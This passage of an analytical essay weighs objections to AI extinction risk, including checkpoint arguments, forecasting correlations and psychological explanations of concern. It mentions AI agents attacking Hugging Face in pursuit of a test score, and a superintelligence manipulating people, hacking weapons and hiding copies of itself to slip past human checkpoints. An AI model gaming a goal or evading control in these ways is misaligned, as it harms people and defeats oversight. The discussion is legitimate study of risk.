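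Häggström also leaves open the possibility of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody wants. A superintelligence that discovered such truths might act on them, or might understand them without caring. Müller and Cannon object that understanding without caring would need its own defence, but so would the assumption that understanding a moral truth always motivates one to act on it.

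The dispute is about what is possible, but the decision rule needs a probability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some writers defend the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have bad goals, then argue as if they had shown that it probably would. Häggström's reply doesn't show that the risk is large. Müller and Cannon don't claim that the risk is zero, allow that they may have made a mistake, and say the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

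### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

Other objections are more common in newspapers than in philosophy journals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three of them as lists of premises and rejects all three, at least in their ambitious forms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023.

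The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and violating privacy. Such talk supposedly attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and shifts the focus of companies' statements and politicians' bills to future risks. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the alarm. In September 2024, the governor of California vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks after signing several about current problems such as deepfakes.

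These examples show that politicians can still deal with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The experiments in the next section address that more directly by testing how warnings affect people's concern. Even if talking about the danger does distract people from present harms, that isn't evidence that the danger is small. Price criticises a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday, and asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk.

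According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor foresight. On this view, society already has good reasons to reduce these failings, so there is little need to study takeovers by superintelligent systems. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human failings would prevent many harms, but point out that several research teams could each act reasonably and still together produce something dangerous. Someone might call that a failing too, but if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

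They add that people may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since OpenAI says its own leaders didn't realise why communication between agents mattered. A general effort to make people more careful might not have taught them that.

According to the checkpoints argument, people would have several chances to stop a superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. In the shortest version, from the psychologist Steven Pinker, people just don't build a malevolent and all-powerful computer. Blake Richards and his co-authors add that an AI system would have a reason to preserve people because it would need them to supply its energy and chips.

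Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence existed because, they argue, it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. They infer these abilities mostly from the definition of superintelligence, so their reply has the same weakness as the chess analogy. A being that greatly exceeds people in every field would probably get past the checkpoints, but that doesn't show how capable a real system would be when it first reached a checkpoint.

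Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence a more promising chance to stop. Developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, which may be difficult because new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and then cooperate. The paper notes that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023. This shows that companies can have a chance to stop and not take it, though it is weak evidence about what they would do after a frightening incident.

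### Autonomy and physical limits

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology in his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. An earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *The Myth of AGI*, traces the fear of AGI to three related fallacies. Two of Mueller's objections concern autonomy and physical limits.

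The objection about autonomy is that machines pursue the goals people give them and don't develop purposes of their own. The argument from specification gaming doesn't depend on machines having their own purposes, because a machine can do harm while pursuing a goal it was given. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did it for the sake of a test score.

Physical limits are a more serious difficulty for the takeover argument. An AI system runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repair, and it can't move anything through intelligence alone. A causal model of a takeover would have to show how the system keeps its hardware running while people try to stop it, and most published accounts leave this out. Physical limits would not prevent all serious harm, since a system can act through computer networks and through people it pays or deceives. These limits matter mainly for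 Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise.

Mueller prefers specific policies for specific uses. As Tess Malone summarises his view, doctors should regulate medical AI and lawyers should deal with AI and copyright. Such policies are much less disruptive than a halt, and are worth having even if the risk of extinction is zero. They suit harms that arise within one profession, but not an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's internal test.

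## Whether concern reflects a general disposition to perceive threats

While Mueller's objections concern what AI systems can do, other critics look at the people who worry about AI. Some people have a threat disposition, a stable tendency to judge many unrelated things dangerous, and their fear of AI may come from it. If so, they would be alarmed about something else if AI had not been invented.

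According to this hypothesis, people who fear AI more than their neighbours do also tend to be more afraid of epidemics, wars and pesticides, and their concern is therefore poor evidence about AI. The psychological claim can be true even if the conclusion about evidence is false, and nearly all the data bear on the psychological claim.

### Hanson on fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related case in his 2023 blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. After four decades among futurists and their audiences, he thinks most people are vaguely optimistic about the future but become deeply uncomfortable when somebody describes a distant one in plausible detail. The belief that it's all science fiction usually protects them from this discomfort. ChatGPT weakened that belief by giving everyone a glimpse of a world full of capable machines. Hanson compares the reaction to AI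 with the public's rejection of nuclear energy fifty years ago and, more recently, of human genetic engineering. He worries that people will vote against each big change they can see coming until progress stops.

Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on psychology. Human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If it does, our human descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, and they may become more powerful than us within our lifetimes. He thinks this is close to the scenario that frightens people most, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. That scenario differs in that the AI would be made of metal and mathematics, would change faster (implausibly fast, in his view), and would be less likely than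 a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans.

One reader pointed out that Hanson's list of differences doesn't highlight the death of all humans, though Hanson does say that nobody can be sure the older generation would survive in his scenario either. He adds that most people who answered him worry far more about AI than about strange descendants, because they presume descendants would still share much of what we value. He says they can't explain much about why. A partial explanation is that human descendants would still need air, food and a tolerable climate, so a world that suited them would probably keep us alive too, whatever they thought of our customs.

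Hanson's explanation differs from the threat-disposition explanation in two ways. He describes a reaction that most people share, which can't explain why some people fear AI and others don't. He also predicts fear of new and vividly imagined technologies, not of asteroids or old diseases. Another reader objected that he and many of his friends welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could eliminate humanity, as humans have eliminated less intelligent species. This is an anecdote, but it suggests an easy test. If Hanson is right, people who fear AI should also tend to oppose nuclear power and gene editing when asked about them.

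### Correlated forecasts

The best evidence for a general disposition comes from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from several sources. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their estimates were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Those best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of danger.

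FRI's announcement doesn't give a figure for the correlation. A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and its square, *r*², is the share of the variance that two sets of answers have in common. If *r* between the estimates for AI and for nuclear war were 0.8, predicting each person's AI estimate from their nuclear estimate, using the best straight line, would give squared errors 64 per cent smaller on average than guessing the group's mean every time. The remaining 36 per cent of the variance in AI estimates would not be accounted for by this linear relationship.

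| Correlation (*r*) | Shared variance (*r*²) | Of 100 people in the more worried half on one topic, number also in the more worried half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.07 | 0.5% | 52 |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57 |
| 0.48 | 23% | 66 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80 |

The last column, which assumes that answers follow a bell curve, shows that some correlations are weaker than they look. At a correlation of 0.22, knowing that someone is in the more worried half on one topic only raises the chance of correctly guessing their half on the other from 50 to 57 per cent.

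Even a very high correlation wouldn't show that people overestimate the danger of AI. Suppose three people put nuclear war at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per cent and AI at 1, 2 and 3 per cent. The correlation is perfect, and would still be perfect if all three multiplied their AI estimates by ten. A correlation measures whether the same people are above average on both topics, however high the averages are. A disposition to perceive threats could therefore explain why one participant gives a higher number than another without explaining why the whole group rates AI above nuclear war.

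### Other reasons why estimates rise together

Temperament is only one possible cause of the pattern. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggests that participants may disagree about how fragile the world is, including whether regulators generally respond well. Anyone who thinks governments are incompetent should give higher risk estimates for epidemics, nuclear crises and dangerous AI systems, because the same governments would have to contain all three. People can support or challenge this belief with evidence, such as how governments handled COVID.

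The dangers may also cause one another. In FRI's later study of people who disagreed about AI, a war of at least a year between major powers by 2030 was one of the events that would have changed the concerned group's estimates most. Karger explains that such a war could accelerate investment in AI, which could make biological attacks easier. A participant who thinks war is likely therefore has a reason to raise all three estimates.

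Some people may expect technology in general to change faster. The tournament's experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the progress that AI went on to make, and they were also more optimistic about clean energy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Cheap hydrogen isn't a threat, so a general tendency to expect rapid change need not be a tendency to perceive threats. However, different specialists answered the questions on AI and on energy, so the forecasts don't show that the same individuals expected faster progress in both.

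Differences in how people use numbers could also produce a correlation. Two participants may both regard extinction as hardly worth considering, yet one writes 0.1 per cent and the other 0.00001 per cent. If each does the same on every topic, their answers will be correlated across topics even though neither is more afraid. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, shows that the tournament's forecasts varied enough for such differences to matter. He converted the forecasts into yearly risks, left out the zeros, and compared the participant at the 95th percentile with the one at the 5th. The higher estimate was about 489,000 times the lower for extinction by AI, and almost 6,000 times for extinction by nuclear war.

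Seven of the 163 answers about AI were exactly zero, as were ten of the 161 about nuclear war. Superforecasters gave six of the zeros for AI and eight of those for nuclear war. Grilo calls such forecasts unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but he supposes the forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low. People who round tiny risks down to zero would presumably do so for any tiny risk.

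Combining the two groups might also inflate the correlation. If superforecasters gave low numbers on every topic and experts gave high ones, the combined list would show a strong correlation even if there were none within either group. The groups differed in more than temperament. For example, only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members discuss all of these dangers, compared with a far higher share of the experts.

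A few extra questions would help to separate the explanations. Organisers could ask the same participants about unlikely good events, such as a cure for most cancers within ten years. People who habitually give high estimates would do so here too, as would people who expect rapid change. People who see threats everywhere would give high estimates only for the disasters. Organisers could also ask about dangers that governments could do little about, such as a nearby exploding star, because doubts about institutions should have little effect on those answers.

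### What surveys of the public measured

A survey of the public seems at first to support the hypothesis more directly. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States in October 2025 to rate, from 0 to 4, their concern about 16 issues. These ranged from low-quality AI content, scams and lost jobs to autonomous weapons and superintelligence. About half the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each issue, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples.

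People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others. Every pair of concerns had a positive correlation, with a mean of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about 50 per cent of the variance in the answers. (A factor is an underlying quantity that statisticians infer from the way answers vary together.) Travis M. treats the correlations and the factor as two kinds of evidence for a general level of concern, but they are nearly the same fact. If each of 16 questions has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.48, the largest component has a variance of:

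1 + (15 × 0.48) = 8.2, or 51 per cent of the total of 16

Half the variance is roughly what we should expect from the average correlation. On average, two concerns share much less of their variance, about 23 per cent.

The bigger problem is that all 16 questions were about AI. Someone who distrusts technology companies, or who lost a job to a chatbot, could be worried about all 16 and about little else. Other participants may choose high ratings on any questionnaire. To detect a general disposition to perceive threats, the survey would also have needed questions about unrelated dangers, such as asteroids and food additives.

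The answers also varied in ways that general alarm wouldn't explain. Participants were much less concerned about AI systems suffering than about anything else on the list. More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about AI causing inequality (*r* = −0.22) and discrimination (*r* = −0.16), though they were no less concerned about AI overall. Fifty-five per cent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35 per cent were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives, and 2.4 per cent worried more about themselves than about society. This pattern looks more like an opinion about the state of the world than like anxiety, which might be expected to make people fear for themselves first.

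A dozen characteristics, including age, income, politics and knowledge of AI, together accounted for only 8 per cent of the variance in participants' overall concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. The result for knowledge of AI can't be generalised to specialists, since only 10 of the 403 participants called themselves experts.

### Personality and dislike of AI

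Psychologists have tested more directly whether personality predicts how people feel about AI. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) developed a 12-item questionnaire on what people think and feel about AI and whether they want to use it, with higher scores meaning warmer attitudes. After registering their predictions, they gave the questionnaire and standard personality tests to 298 Americans from an online panel.

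They expected neurotic people, who are more prone to anxiety and more easily upset by stress, to dislike AI. Earlier studies had found that such people felt more uneasy after encountering a humanlike robot and had different views on self-driving cars. But neuroticism had almost no relation to general attitudes towards AI (*r* = −0.07). A sample of 298 people could have missed a weak link, but the data are hard to reconcile with a correlation stronger than about −0.18, which would still mean only 3 per cent of shared variance. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that worry about AI is an expression of general anxiety.

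Conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe in conspiracies, predicted less favourable attitudes to AI. Researchers measure this by asking people whether they agree, for instance, that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. Among people alike in age, gender and the other traits, those who scored one standard deviation higher on conspiracy mentality scored on average 0.22 standard deviations lower on attitudes to AI (*β* = −0.22). The simple correlation was also −0.22, or about 5 per cent of shared variance.

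More agreeable people liked AI better (*β* = 0.27), and older people liked it less (*β* = −0.17). Together, the eleven characteristics explained 14 per cent of the variance in attitudes, of which conspiracy mentality accounted for 4 percentage points.

Stein and colleagues think trust explains both of the main results, because agreeable people tend to trust others and people with a conspiracy mentality don't. If so, the study is better evidence that negative attitudes towards AI reflect doubt about institutions than that they reflect a disposition to see threats. It also doesn't show whether distrust of institutions came before distrust of AI. A person who distrusts governments may come to distrust AI, but someone who has read about companies misusing personal data may have started to distrust both institutions and AI at once. The researchers stress that negative attitudes towards AI may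 be justified.

Their questionnaire also measures how people feel about AI and using it, which is different from whether they expect a catastrophe. An office worker who finds chatbots tedious and refuses to use them would get a low score without expecting anyone to die. A researcher who loves building AI systems and uses them all day might get a high score, even if she sees a 10 per cent chance that they will cause human extinction. The coefficient of −0.22 is therefore not an estimate for belief in a catastrophe.

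Applying results from online panels to the specialists who argue about extinction would be just as risky. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, proposes giving personality tests to participants in such tournaments. The reader expects those most concerned about AI to be more neurotic, because neuroticism resembles a strong prior belief that the world is dangerous. They should also be more open to unusual ideas, the reader argues, since signing up to argue with strangers about the end of the world is an unusual choice. The reader suggests comparing them with university staff who work on other subjects and are equally short of time.

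Neuroticism would make people afraid, whereas openness would make them willing to consider strange arguments, including ones with cheerful conclusions. In the study by Stein and colleagues, more open people liked AI slightly better (*r* = 0.14). So the specialists who worry about extinction may well be unusual more in their curiosity than in their fearfulness.

### What the disposition fails to explain

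If the tournament's experts were simply more fearful than its superforecasters, the two groups should have disagreed about every danger to a similar degree. FRI reports that they were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but this apparent evidence against the hypothesis depends partly on measuring the gaps in percentage points. For human extinction by 2100, the groups' median estimates differed by 2.6 percentage points for AI and by about half a point for nuclear war, where the experts gave 0.55 per cent and the superforecasters 0.074 per cent. The ratios are almost the same, with the experts' estimate 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war.

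A disposition that multiplied every fear by the same factor would produce this pattern. So the comparison between AI and nuclear war is not much evidence either way, though it at first looks like the best evidence against the hypothesis. The two gaps also involve different specialists, one group answering as experts on AI and the other as experts on nuclear war. People who choose to study a danger may be the ones who take it most seriously, whatever their general temperament.

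Natural dangers are more of a problem for the hypothesis, because a general tendency to see threats would presumably extend to asteroids, and the two groups nearly agreed on those. The groups also disagreed proportionally less about catastrophe than about extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction from any cause was 6 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. So the superforecasters also gave catastrophe a substantial probability, but they were more confident that some people would survive.

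The philosopher Toby Ord is an individual counterexample, because he is much more worried about AI than about nuclear war. In *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10 per cent for AI but only 0.1 per cent for nuclear war. His nuclear estimate is close to the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent, while his AI estimate is about 26 times theirs. His figures also cover permanent disasters other than extinction and run to 2120, so they aren't strictly comparable with the superforecasters', but those differences apply to both dangers.

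The superforecasters also saw AI as a risk, rating it about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, much as the experts did. The sceptics in FRI's later study put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over a thousand years at 30 per cent, an estimate that people with a calm disposition would be unlikely to give.

Dispositions may matter mainly where there is little evidence, and this more limited hypothesis fits the data better. It would explain why the two groups agreed about asteroids but not about AI. It would also fit another FRI result, which the commenter on personality calls strange. The forecasters most and least concerned about AI agreed well on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed strongly about extinction. If the hypothesis is right, though, temperament would influence the calm forecasts for 2100 as much as the worried ones.

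### What a frightening headline does

Surveys taken at one moment can't show how concern responds to information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested that response in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits. Differences between the groups must therefore come from the headlines or from chance.

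Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. Participants who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but they remained just as concerned about immediate harms such as biased decisions. Every group worried considerably more about the immediate harms. The experiments therefore showed no sign of distraction, at least in the concerns people stated shortly after reading a headline. Legislators with a crowded timetable, or foundations with a fixed budget, might react differently.

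The experiments are less direct evidence about the threat disposition, but they show that concern about extinction isn't fixed by personality, since a few headlines can raise it. This is also a reason to be cautious about surveys, because a headline that changes someone's stated concern may contain no good evidence. A disposition to perceive threats could still affect how strongly each person reacts. To test this, researchers would have to measure the disposition before showing the headlines, then compare the reactions of people with high and low scores.

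### From the origin of a belief to its truth

Even if future studies show that people who fear AI fear most things, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. For example, a man who checks his smoke detectors every night because of an anxiety disorder will sometimes be right that a battery is flat.

The origin of a belief can still matter, because it affects how much we learn from somebody holding it. Suppose you put the chance of some danger at 5 per cent and ask for advice. One adviser warns people in 90 per cent of cases when the danger is real and in 10 per cent of cases when it isn't. If she warns you, your estimate should rise to 32 per cent. A second adviser is much more fearful and warns people in 90 per cent of cases when the danger is real and in 80 per cent when it isn't. His warning should raise your estimate only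 to 5.6 per cent. A third, who warns everybody about everything, should leave it at 5 per cent.

None of these warnings lowers the estimate below 5 per cent. If you had moved to 32 per cent because you mistook the second adviser for the first, discovering his disposition would be a good reason to go back to 5.6 per cent, but not to zero. The hypothesis can therefore justify giving less weight to the opinions of worried experts, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

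An anxious disposition is an even weaker objection to arguments that other people can check. If an anxious engineer says that a bridge has a crack, her colleagues can inspect it. In the same way, a calm reader can examine Carlsmith's premises, repeat an experiment on goal misgeneralisation, or read the records of the attack on Hugging Face. But fearful people may search harder for reasons to be afraid, and a long search can turn up plausible arguments for almost anything. The number of published arguments for doom is therefore weak evidence, and readers have to judge each one on its merits.

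The same test applies to people who aren't worried. An adviser who offers reassurance in 90 per cent of safe cases and 80 per cent of dangerous ones should lower your estimate of danger only from 5 to 4.5 per cent. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson describes most people's usual calm about the future as a "simple faith" that it can't really happen, which they haven't reached by examining the evidence. Anyone who dismisses fear of AI because of its psychological origin should dismiss this calm for the same reason. Hanson's diagnosis also applies to him, since his prediction that frightened voters will halt progress is itself an alarming story about the future.

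A good forecasting record doesn't settle whether calm is justified. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's first 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Someone strongly disposed to expect nothing dramatic would also have done well on those questions, and would have given the same answers even if one of the disasters had been about to occur.
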